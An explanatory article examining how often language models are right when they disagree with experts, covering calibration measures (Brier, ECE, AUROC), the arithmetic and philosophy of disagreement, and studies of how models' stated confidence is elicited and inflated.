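# Overconfidence and self-assessment when language models disagree with experts

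## What it means for a model to dissent and to know whether it is right

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Their answers to factual questions usually match what experts believe, but occasionally an answer contradicts the experts, often with a statement of how sure the model is. The reader then has to decide how much to trust the claim. Researchers have measured how often models are right when they disagree with experts, and whether models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

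A radiologist read software developer Antoine Finkelstein's shoulder MRI and found a partial-thickness tear in the subscapularis, a rotator cuff tendon. The clinic proposed aggressive treatment the same day. Finkelstein gave the raw scan, several hundred image files, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which after about an hour returned a report describing the tendon as intact. He then gave the model the radiologist's findings and had it weigh the two readings against each other. It still reported mild degeneration where the tendon attaches and no identifiable tear, with moderate to high confidence. In HotHardware's *Claude AI Reviewed An MRI And Challenged A Doctor's Diagnosis*, Finkelstein acknowledges that the clinic and the model could both be wrong.

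Suppose a model overrules a radiologist and describes its confidence as "moderate to high". That phrase is little help in deciding how much to believe the model until someone has collected a few hundred other scans on which the same model overruled a radiologist in the same words, and has counted how often it was right.

### Dissent and its look-alikes

A model dissents when its answer contradicts what most qualified experts hold and it can state the expert view correctly. Disagreeing with one radiologist does not by itself count. Before Finkelstein turned to the scan, he asked GPT 5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, about his clinic's treatment plan. The model questioned the use of shockwave therapy because guidance generally discourages it for rotator cuff disorders like his, so it was disagreeing with the clinic but agreeing with the profession.

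Requiring that the model can state the expert view excludes answers that look like dissent but come from a mistake about what experts think. *ClimateX* (2023) tested whether models could tell how confident climate scientists were in statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The models of the time, including GPT-4, consistently overestimated the scientists' confidence in statements that the scientists had rated low or medium, and they almost never replied that they did not know. Models make similar mistakes when they summarize research. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, who tested ten models on almost 5,000 summaries of scientific texts and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. A reader who compares such a summary with the field's real position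 will see a disagreement, but the model has only misreported that position.

Other apparent dissents are errors on questions that the model does not treat as controversial. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a study in which researchers asked chatbots health questions, many of them with a single answer that agreed with scientific consensus, and two experts in each subject rated the replies. The researchers designed the questions to push the models toward misinformation, so the failure rate in the title probably overstates what an ordinary user would see. A chatbot that gives bad advice under this pressure has not considered the consensus and rejected it.

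When a model's answer contradicts expert opinion, asking it what the experts believe usually shows whether it is dissenting. Suppose most cardiologists hold that a drug helps, and a model answers that it does not. If the model, when asked what most cardiologists think, answers that they also consider the drug useless, it has misreported their view. If it reports their view correctly but then withdraws its own answer, that answer was probably a slip. The model is dissenting only if it reports their view correctly and still stands by its own answer.

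Studies that compare models with experts often don't test whether a model that disagrees knows what the experts think. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) put 885 economic propositions to 15 models and compared their answers with the votes of a standing panel of leading academic economists. xAI's Grok 4.1 missed the panel's most common answer on 54.8% of the propositions, while reporting an average confidence of 8.4 out of 10. Most of these misses don't amount to dissent, because they were only one step away on a five-step scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", such as "Agree" where the panel's most common vote was "Strongly Agree". Grok 4.1 was more than one step away on about 22% of the propositions. The prompt asked each model only for its own answer, not for the panel's, so the study can't show in which of these cases Grok 4.1 knew the panel's view.

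### Agreement with experts and agreement with the facts

Experts have seen more of the data than other people and they catch one another's mistakes, so a claim that most of them accept is more likely to be true than one that most of them reject. But they can all be wrong, and a score against expert opinion measures only how well a model reproduces that opinion.

Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that they score answers against the panel's most frequent vote, so where a plurality of 40% chose "Agree", "Agree" counts as correct. The economists themselves matched their panel's most frequent vote only 52.4% of the time, against 63.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model therefore predicted the panel's opinion better than the average panelist did, but this doesn't show that it knows more economics. Panelists who reported the highest confidence matched that vote less often than moderately confident ones,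 apparently because people who hold a minority view tend to hold it firmly, and the votes don't show whether those minorities were right.

Scoring a model against the expert panel's answers is a poor way to judge its dissent, because it counts every disagreement as an error. A model that contradicts the panel at 90% confidence and is later proved right loses as many points as one that contradicts it at 90% confidence and is wrong.

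The alternative is to score the model and the experts against a standard that neither of them supplied. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), a team at Beth Israel in Boston graded an AI model and two experienced physicians on how accurately they diagnosed emergency patients at three moments between triage and hospital admission. The model and the physicians used the same electronic records, and the model was more accurate. *EconCausal* (2025) applied one answer key to models and three economists. The economists' accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 70.0% depending on the task, and on one task they scored below the models in both economics and finance. Two physicians and three economists are too few to support ranking models above either profession, but the results show that experts can be the less accurate side of a disagreement, which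 a comparison with expert votes could not show.

### Calibration and discrimination

A reader can't decide what to do with a particular answer from a model's accuracy alone. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology benchmark in which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 16 models 200 cases and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each diagnosis. A confident correct diagnosis earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" lost no points. Human radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on raw accuracy. The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

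Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Models commonly miss calibration through overconfidence, meaning that their average confidence is higher than the share of their answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the confidence values are. A model "knows" whether it is right, in the only sense these measurements can test, when its confidence has both properties. Gürdal and Torul warn against reading more into "knows", because models do not believe in their confidence scores, which are outputs of a learned function that may or may not track accuracy.

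Three standard measures turn these properties into numbers. The formulas below follow Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, a study of open mathematical conjectures. Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take a model that has given five answers:

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared gap |
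|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |

The **Brier score** is the average squared gap between confidence and result:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here the gaps add up to 1.36, and a fifth of that gives a score of 0.272, where zero is perfect. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, so this model would have done slightly better by doing the same. For comparison, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports scores of 0.023 for expert forecasters and 0.135 for o3, then a leading OpenAI model. A forecaster who always put 85% on the outcome that occurred would score about the same as the experts, and one who always put 63% on it would score about the same as o3.

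The **expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts answers into bands of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, with each band weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|I_b|}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

$I_b$ is the set of answers in band $b$, and $\bar p_b$ and $\bar y_b$ are their average confidence and accuracy. In the 0.9 band, one of the two answers is right, so the model is overconfident by 0.4. In the 0.7 band, both are right, so it is underconfident by 0.3. The single answer at 0.6 is wrong, a gap of 0.6. The bands hold 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of the answers, so the ECE is 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.40. Average confidence is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by only 0.16 overall. The ECE is larger because it adds the sizes of the gaps, so the underconfident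 band doesn't offset the others. With one or two answers in a band, most of the gap is luck, so the ECE needs hundreds of answers before it means much.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

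$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer at 0.9 ties with the wrong one at 0.9 and ranks above the one at 0.6. Each right answer at 0.7 ranks below the wrong one at 0.9 and above the one at 0.6. Counting the tie as half, the total is 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58, a little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

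A forecaster can have either property without the other. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer five questions and get two right. Ann assigns 0.95 confidence to her right answers and 0.85 to her wrong ones. Ben assigns 0.40 to every answer.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |

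Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of his answers to trust. Ann is always more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones, although her numbers are badly calibrated. Someone with her past record could replace 0.95 with "almost certainly right" and 0.85 with "almost certainly wrong", but Ben's numbers can't be fixed this way. Ben still gets the better Brier score, which combines calibration and ranking.

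Real models show milder versions of this contrast. In Gürdal and Torul's data, Grok 4 reported 77.4% confidence on average but matched the panel on 59.0% of propositions, with an expected calibration error of 0.187. It was, however, more likely to match the panel when it was more confident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a smaller error, 0.151, but its confidence had no detectable relation to whether it matched.

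A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident when it disagrees with experts. Imagine a model that gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 90 right, which is perfect calibration. If ten of those answers contradict the experts and only three of the ten are right, the model is 90% confident but 30% accurate on the answers where a reader most needs its confidence to be reliable. Gürdal and Torul found a similar pattern. Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower ECE than the human economists because they were well calibrated on settled questions, which dominate the average, but they were severely miscalibrated on contested ones.

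### A norm that depends on self-assessment

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models and is used in training them. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also admit what it does not know, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy counts as a breach of honesty. But Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people that nudging them toward those views could have an outsized effect on society.

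Under the calibration clause, Claude should follow the evidence, even if that means contradicting an official position. Claude must therefore judge whether the evidence is good enough. A rule of deference would be much easier to follow, since the model would only have to report the official position correctly, but it would then repeat every official mistake, including those it could have noticed. Anthropic's rule allows the model to correct such mistakes, but the model will also make some confident errors of its own. Whether the rule works better than deference depends on how often the model is right when it dissents.

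It also depends on the kind of miscalibration. If Claude's confidence behaved like Ann's, Anthropic could measure the distortion and train it away, or a careful user could adjust for it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that predates the constitution, behaved much more like Ben, except that it was poorly calibrated. In Gürdal and Torul's test, it averaged 79.8% confidence, matched the panel on 56.8% of propositions, and was 0.01 points more confident on a ten-point scale when it matched than when it did not. Even if a model like that followed the clause exactly, its readers would have no way to tell its good reasons from its bad ones.

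## How likely the model is to be right before its reasons are heard

When a model contradicts the experts, a reader can estimate the chance that it is right without following its argument or knowing the subject. To do this, the reader needs to know how often the model and the experts are each right on questions of that kind.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

Take 10,000 yes/no questions on which the model is right 95% of the time and the experts 97%, where "the experts" means the answer that most of them give. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to be wrong where the experts are wrong than anywhere else. The questions then divide like this:

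| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 9,215 | 285 |
| Model wrong | 485 | 15 |

The model and the experts disagree on 770 questions, and the model is right on 285 of them, or 37%. Write $m$ for the model's accuracy and $e$ for the experts':

$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{m(1-e)}{m(1-e) + (1-m)e}$$

The numerator is the chance that the model is right and the experts are wrong. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the experts are right and the model is wrong, which is the only other way they can disagree on a yes/no question.

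If the model gives 95% confidence to all 10,000 answers, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is right on 99.8% of the 9,230 answers that match the experts' and on 37% of the other 770, so its confidence is 58 points too high when it disagrees with them. A model that corrected for this would cut its confidence from 95% to 37% on learning that the experts disagreed, and would then favour their answer. With these accuracies, it should keep disagreeing only if something about the question indicates that it is one of the 285 disagreements where the model is right.

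The result reverses when the experts are weaker. If they are right on 80% of the questions and the model is still right on 95%, they disagree 2,300 times and the model is right in 1,900 of those cases, or 83%. A stated confidence of 95% in those cases is still 12 points too high.

The same formula is easier to use as odds. A model that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, and experts who are right 97% of the time have odds of about 32 to 1. Dividing 19 by 32 gives odds of about 0.59 to 1 that the model is right when they disagree, which is a 37% chance. If the two sides are equally accurate, each has a 50% chance of being right, whether their accuracy is 60% or 99%.

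The odds form also shows how much the result depends on the experts' accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, its chance of being right in a disagreement is 50% when the experts are right 95% of the time, 37% when they are right 97% of the time, and 16% when they are right 99% of the time. Nobody can tell from a general impression of a field whether its consensus is right 97% or 99% of the time, so the formula gives a rough range at best.

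The model's chance of being right also depends on whether it has contradicted one expert or most of them. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority of eleven such experts is right 98.8% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time has an 83% chance of being right when it disagrees with one expert and an 18% chance when it disagrees with the majority. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a person who gets one answer to an arithmetic problem, while 99 others just as good at arithmetic get another, should become extremely confident in the others' answer. He adds that the weight a group's view deserves depends on how independently its members reached their conclusions. Eleven experts who learned from the same textbooks and rely on the same few studies provide less evidence than eleven independent ones, so the model's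 real chance of being right against a consensus lies somewhere between 18% and 83%.

On questions with more than two possible answers, the model and the experts can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose each is right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the model is right 37.5% of the time, the experts are right 37.5% of the time, and neither is right 25% of the time. If one side is right 95% of the time and the other 97%, the chance that both are wrong makes almost no difference because it is so small.

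### Errors that the model and the experts share

The model's errors and the experts' errors are unlikely to be independent. Language models learn from text that experts wrote, including text in which the experts were mistaken. Some questions are also hard for everyone, which is enough by itself to make errors overlap. Suppose the model and the experts all get 9,000 of the 10,000 questions right because they are easy. On the other 1,000, the model is right half the time, the experts are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their overall accuracies are still 95% and 97%, but they now disagree only on the hard questions, where the model alone is right on 150 and the experts alone are right on 350. The model's chance of being right in a disagreement drops from 37% to 30%.

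Let $s$ be the share of all questions on which both are wrong. The model is then right alone on a share $1-e-s$ and the experts are right alone on a share $1-m-s$, which gives

$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{1-e-s}{(1-e-s)+(1-m-s)}$$

The experts are wrong on 3% of questions and the model on 5%. If they are wrong together on 2%, the experts are wrong alone on 1% and the model is wrong alone on 3%, so the model is right in 25% of disagreements. If the model is instead right on 97% of questions and the experts on 95%, the model is right in 63% of disagreements when their errors are independent and 75% when they are wrong together on 2% of questions.

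Shared errors make the more accurate side more likely to be right in a disagreement, because they never cause disagreements themselves. Excluding them removes the same number of errors from each side, which is a larger fraction of the more accurate side's errors. The experts make 3 errors for every 5 of the model's, so if 2 of these are shared, disagreements contain 1 expert error for every 3 model errors. If the model repeated every mistake the experts made, it would never be right in a disagreement.

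Agreement is also weaker evidence when errors overlap. With independent errors, the model and the experts are both wrong on about 1 in 600 of the questions on which they agree. With 2% shared errors, the figure is about 1 in 50. A reader who treats a model's agreement as confirmation of an expert opinion is relying partly on what the model learned from those same experts.

### Dissents that the model volunteers

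The formula applies to a model that answers every question. In conversation, a model may contradict the experts only when its confidence is high. The reader then sees only some of the disagreements, and the share in which the model is right depends on its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Return to the 770 disagreements, of which 285 are correct dissents and 485 are wrong ones. The table shows what reaches the reader under three invented assumptions about the model's confidence:

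| Model's confidence | Correct dissents volunteered | Wrong dissents volunteered | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher when it is right | 60% (171) | 20% (97) | 64% |
| Unrelated to being right | 40% (114) | 40% (194) | 37% |
| Higher when it is wrong | 40% (114) | 60% (291) | 28% |

The case in the third row is possible when the model has learned a popular misconception. It would have seen the false claim stated firmly many times, and would report more confidence in it than in a correct answer it pieced together from scattered evidence.

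For a volunteered dissent to deserve 95% confidence, the model would have to be about 32 times as likely to volunteer a dissent when it is right as when it is wrong. A ratio of 1.7 is enough to bring the chance that the dissent is right to 50%, because the odds against the model start at about 1.7 to 1.

The disagreements a model volunteers also tend to have similarly high confidence, because the model filters out those it is less sure of. A reader who has already accounted for this filtering shouldn't raise their estimate that the model is right again because it sounds sure. A success rate measured on a benchmark that forced the model to answer every question doesn't carry over to the disagreements it volunteers.

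### What philosophers say about disagreement

The reader's figures for the model and the experts have to come from evidence other than the disputed question. Otherwise, someone persuaded by the model's argument could lower the experts' figure for being wrong about that question, and the formula would return the conclusion they started with. Philosophers have debated whether lowering it for this reason is ever legitimate, mostly through cases of peer disagreement, in which two people with the same evidence and similar ability reach opposite conclusions.

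Elga defends the equal weight view. When a person learns that someone disagrees with them, they should give themselves the same probability of being right as they would have before thinking the issue through, supposing that such a disagreement would arise. If they would have thought the other person equally likely to be right, that probability is 50%. Despite its name, the view also covers advisers who are better or worse than oneself, so it is consistent with the 37% in the example above.

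His argument for it starts with two friends who watch the same horse races and are, as far as either knows, equally good judges. They disagree about who won in a series of races. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time, then after enough disagreements that friend could be nearly certain of being the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd. The same problem arises with the 770 disagreements. A person who accepted the model's 95% each time would conclude, without checking any answers, that the model was right in about 730 of them, and so that the experts were wrong on at least 7% of all the questions, more than double their actual error rate of 3%.

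The view takes into account the circumstances of a particular disagreement. Suppose one of two friends can't think straight in hot weather, and the other expected beforehand that this friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements. On a hot day, the second friend should then be 80% confident of being right. Elga counts each side's confidence among the circumstances. When two diners split a modest bill and one gets $28 and the other $280, the first may favour $28, because people who find another person's answer absurd are usually right. But if the second diner finds $28 just as absurd, and each has been wrong in about half of such clashes before, the chance that the first is right goes back to 50%. A model's confidence therefore counts only as much as its record in similarly confident dissents warrants, and the experts' confidence counts too.

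Elga's view is less helpful when a dispute covers a whole outlook. In his example, two friends at opposite ends of politics disagree about abortion. The first has already concluded that the second is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't consider the second her equal on abortion and needn't move toward her view. If the first friend sets aside all of the related questions as well, Elga thinks she has no definite opinion left about how reliable the second is. Like the first friend, a model that rejects most of what nutrition scientists believe could treat their "mistakes" on ten related questions as grounds for discounting them on the eleventh. To avoid this, a reader has to estimate the accuracy of both the model and the scientists from questions whose answers they don't dispute.

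Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* calls the underlying rule Independence. Anyone judging the reliability of another person's opinion about a claim must set aside the reasoning that led to their own opinion of it. Under this rule, they can't argue that because the claim is true and the other person denies it, that person is wrong this time and the disagreement can be ignored. If that argument were generally allowed, a non-expert could use it to dismiss any number of experts.

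Critics of the rule point to cases where a person seems entitled to stand firm. Christensen discusses two diners who work out their shares of a bill. If both do it in their heads and get $43 and $45, each should think the two answers about equally likely. But suppose the first diner has worked it out repeatedly on paper and with a reliable calculator and got $43 every time, while the second reports doing the same and getting $45. Most people would say the first diner should stay confident of $43, and critics conclude that this diner must be relying on the disputed calculation.

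Christensen answers that the first diner can stay confident without relying on the result. Two people who check that carefully almost never get different answers, so the most likely explanation is something odd, such as that one of them is joking, lying or drunk. Each diner can rule these out much more easily for themselves than for the other. The first diner could have reasoned this way before the bill arrived, so the argument depends on the method's reliability, not on the result.

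Under this rule, a reader may count in a model's favor the fact that it ran a calculation in three independent ways, if it really did and if answers checked that way are usually right, but not the fact that the calculation shows the experts to be wrong. Unlike the first diner, the reader also has no inside knowledge with which to rule out a strange malfunction on the model's side.

The main objection to such a rule is that it discards good arguments. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two people who study the same evidence for a hypothesis. One gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, which is what the evidence supports. As Kelly reads it, the equal weight view requires both to move to 0.5. He accepts that the one who was right should move somewhat, but he finds it implausible that both should move equally far, since only one misread the evidence.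 In another of his cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but two people give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 and settle on 0.8. The equal weight view would make 0.8 the reasonable opinion, although both misread the evidence. In Kelly's words, the original evidence gets "completely swamped" by facts about what people believe.

Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view. In the abstract of the chapter's first printing, *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he writes that what a person is justified in believing depends on what their total evidence supports. That evidence includes the original evidence and the fact that others disagree. If a model has a sound proof that an accepted theorem is false, the proof is part of the evidence, and a reader who can follow it shouldn't judge the matter on opinions alone.

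Christensen replies that the rule covers only how to respond to the disagreement. The person who misread the evidence responds correctly to the other's opinion by moving to 0.5, but still has the misreading to correct, so the original evidence still matters. The other's mistake misleads the person at 0.2 into moving to 0.5, but it isn't irrational to take seriously evidence that turns out to be misleading. He also agrees with Kelly about a third person who can assess the evidence herself. She should end up below 0.5, because she sees that the evidence favours 0.2 and the two opinions count in opposite directions. He assumes that the other two aren't so much more expert that she should simply adopt their views.

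A reader who can't assess the argument has only the opinions and the records of those who hold them, and Kelly agrees that opinions settle what it is reasonable to believe when a person has nothing else to go on. For that reader, the model's chance of being right stays at 37%, or 25% with the shared errors. A reader who can assess the argument should start from the same figure and then adjust it. If correct dissents come with arguments that survive this reader's scrutiny ten times as often as wrong dissents do, the odds rise from 0.59 to 5.9, a probability of 85%. If wrong dissents come with such arguments just as often, the odds don't change.

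Philosophers still dispute the exact wording of Independence. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's version and endorses a revised one. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean one particular run of reasoning or the type of reasoning. The difference matters for a language model, which can answer the same question fifty times in a few minutes. If Independence excludes only the first run, the other 49 count as new support for the model's dissent, but if it excludes the type of reasoning, they don't. The second reading is safer when a model makes the same mistake each time, because the repeated answers then show only that the model is consistent.

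### Overconfidence in people who reject a consensus

People who strongly oppose a scientific consensus tend to know less and claim to know more. *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (Dolan, 2022) summarizes five studies of this pattern that Nick Light and colleagues published in 2022. The first two included 3,249 American adults. Each person gave their level of support or opposition on one of seven issues, among them vaccination, nuclear power and genetically modified food, and rated their own understanding of it on a seven-point scale. They then answered 34 true-or-false questions on general science, such as whether all insects have eight legs. The more strongly people opposed the consensus, the better they said they understood the issue and the worse they tended to do on the test.

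The researchers measured knowledge with questions that nobody disputes because, as Marginal Revolution's *Confidently Wrong* (2025) points out, it would be circular to call people ignorant for rejecting the consensus. To check whether people's confidence was sincere, the third study let 1,173 people bet on scoring above average on the test. Stronger opponents of the consensus tended to earn less because they overestimated their knowledge. Two smaller studies in 2020 found a similar pattern for COVID-19 vaccines and for policies to contain the disease.

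In Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, Light, who works there, says the team did not find this pattern for climate change, evolution or the Big Bang. He suggests that people think less about their own knowledge when an issue is tied to a political or religious identity.

People can be highly confident in their own understanding whether they accept or reject a consensus. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, surveyed 2,051 British adults about genetics. People with strongly positive or strongly negative attitudes were more confident that they understood the science than people in the middle, but only the most positive group knew enough to justify that confidence. The most negative groups were small (47 people on one question and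 29 on the other), but the U-shaped pattern held when the researchers repeatedly resampled the data with groups of equal size. On these results, someone's confidence is a better sign of how strong their opinion is than of whether it is correct.

These studies compare people with one another, which limits how far their results apply to a language model. A stranger who rejects the consensus on vaccines is probably less informed than average. But a model that rejects it still answers the insect question correctly, so its dissent is weaker evidence of general ignorance. The researchers' method applies better to models than their result does. Anyone can give a model undisputed questions from the field in which it dissents and use its score as a first estimate of $m$. This estimate will often be too high for the disputed question, because undisputed questions tend to be easier and their answers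 appear far more often in the model's training text. The experts are probably less accurate on the disputed question too, by an unknown amount, so only records of how actual disagreements turned out can show whose accuracy falls more.

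## Asking the model how sure it is

Calculating how likely a model is to be right when it disagrees with experts gives the same answer for every disagreement in a field. To help separate the better disagreements from the worse ones, a reader can add a sentence to the prompt asking how confident the model is in a particular answer. The model's stated confidence depends on how the reader asks, and on hard questions it is often well above the model's real chance of being right.

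### Three ways to ask

The simplest way is to ask for a percentage:

> Does a daily low-dose aspirin prevent first heart attacks in healthy people over 70? Answer yes or no, and give your main reason in one sentence. Then estimate the chance that your answer is right, as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 50 is no better than a coin toss.

The prompt asks for the answer first so that the model has something definite to rate. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, used the same order when testing models as graders of school mathematics for the online learning organisation Khan Academy. Burleigh also asked for a probability, because an earlier comparison of prompts had found that small models were best calibrated with this wording. A stated percentage adds a few words to the output and works with any chatbot.

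The second way is to use words. A model can choose a phrase such as "high" from a list, or a reader can look for hedges in its ordinary prose. Checking the calibration of a phrase requires turning it into a number, and the choice of number is somewhat arbitrary. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and counted them as 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. On that scale, Claude's "moderate to high" confidence about Finkelstein's tendon could be anything from 0.5 to 0.83. If a model is right in 80% of the cases that it labels "very high", it is overconfident by 20 points if the phrase counts as 1, but by 13 if it counts as 0.93, the middle of the top seventh of the scale.

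The third way uses the model's token probabilities rather than the text it writes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A researcher can show the model a question with its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of the token "true". If that is 0.72, the model's confidence is 0.72, even if it then writes just "true". This method, P(True), needs a second query and access to token probabilities. Burleigh notes that Anthropic doesn't provide them and that OpenAI switches them off for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

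Researchers can also ask the same question many times or read the model's internal state, at a higher cost in computing or access.

The three methods can give very different results for the same model and questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They asked each model for its confidence in each of the four options, including the three wrong ones. Averaged over the six models in their usual chat form, the expected calibration error was 0.29 for P(True), 0.50 for the phrases and 0.61 for the stated percentage. These errors are so large partly because three-quarters of the rated answers were wrong, so they don't show how large the error would be if a model rated only the option it prefers.

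Token probabilities are not always better calibrated than stated confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer's token, such as the letter C. The calibration errors were similar for the three models they could test, and stated confidence often did slightly better. The models had reasoned in writing first, and a model that has just written that the answer must be C gives the letter C a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

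### What the scale does to the number

Models round their confidence, as people do. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence values from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of five, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Rounding matters little in the middle of the scale but a lot near the top, where a small difference in accuracy can change whether a model that disagrees with experts is probably right. If the experts are right 97% of the time and the model's errors are independent of theirs, the model is right in 37% of disagreements when its own accuracy is 95%, 50% when it is 97%, and 75% when it is 99%. A model that reports only multiples of five has to report all three accuracies as 95% or 100%.

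Some models use even less of the scale. Burleigh asked three small models for confidence in 2,100 grading decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 13 different values and GPT-5.4 nano used 36, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three, and its answers were nearly always close to 100.

The labels on the scale can also affect how much confidence a model reports. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) told models that 25 means a random guess among four options. Some questions asked for facts that were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these, the stronger models tended to report 25 even though they were right considerably more often than one time in four. They probably took 25 from the instructions as the number for "I don't know". Burleigh's prompt described 0 as "no confidence", although a grader who has no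 idea whether a student passed is still right about half the time. A reply of 30 could therefore mean that the model is unsure, or that it thinks the opposite judgement is more likely. Burleigh tried only one wording and warns that others could give different results.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's turn of a chat and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with a percentage and 27 with phrases. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tested, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The percentage prompts also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the position in the chat may not account for the whole effect.

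Exactly one of the four options is correct, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method. That is an average of about 50% to 79% per option, although three of the four are wrong. When the options appeared as the user's answers, the total ranged from about 135% to 243%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it, since it would otherwise have given a different one. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but in the multiple-choice test the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, so its confidence also rose for options it would never have picked. A model that mainly flattered the user would instead rate the user's answers higher.

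The bias also appeared on school mathematics problems, questions built around popular misconceptions and questions without listed options, with average differences of 8 to 20 points. Asking "How sure are you?" in the same chat therefore recreates the conditions that produced the higher numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's instead, which a reader can do by pasting the question and answer into a new chat.

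Pasting the answer into a new chat usually lowers the model's stated confidence. This improved calibration in the researchers' tests, but it does little to show which answers are right. On the multiple-choice questions, three in four of the rated answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have brought it closer to accuracy. The researchers saw no clear separation between confidence in right and wrong answers in either position. If a model's confidence in its disagreement with experts drops from 90% to 70% in a new chat, the reader has mostly removed a bias that affects right and wrong answers alike.

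### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael and colleagues measured how models' confidence changes with difficulty. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which keeps researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result, and gave six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time. Most were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading passages, which were easy for them. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right.

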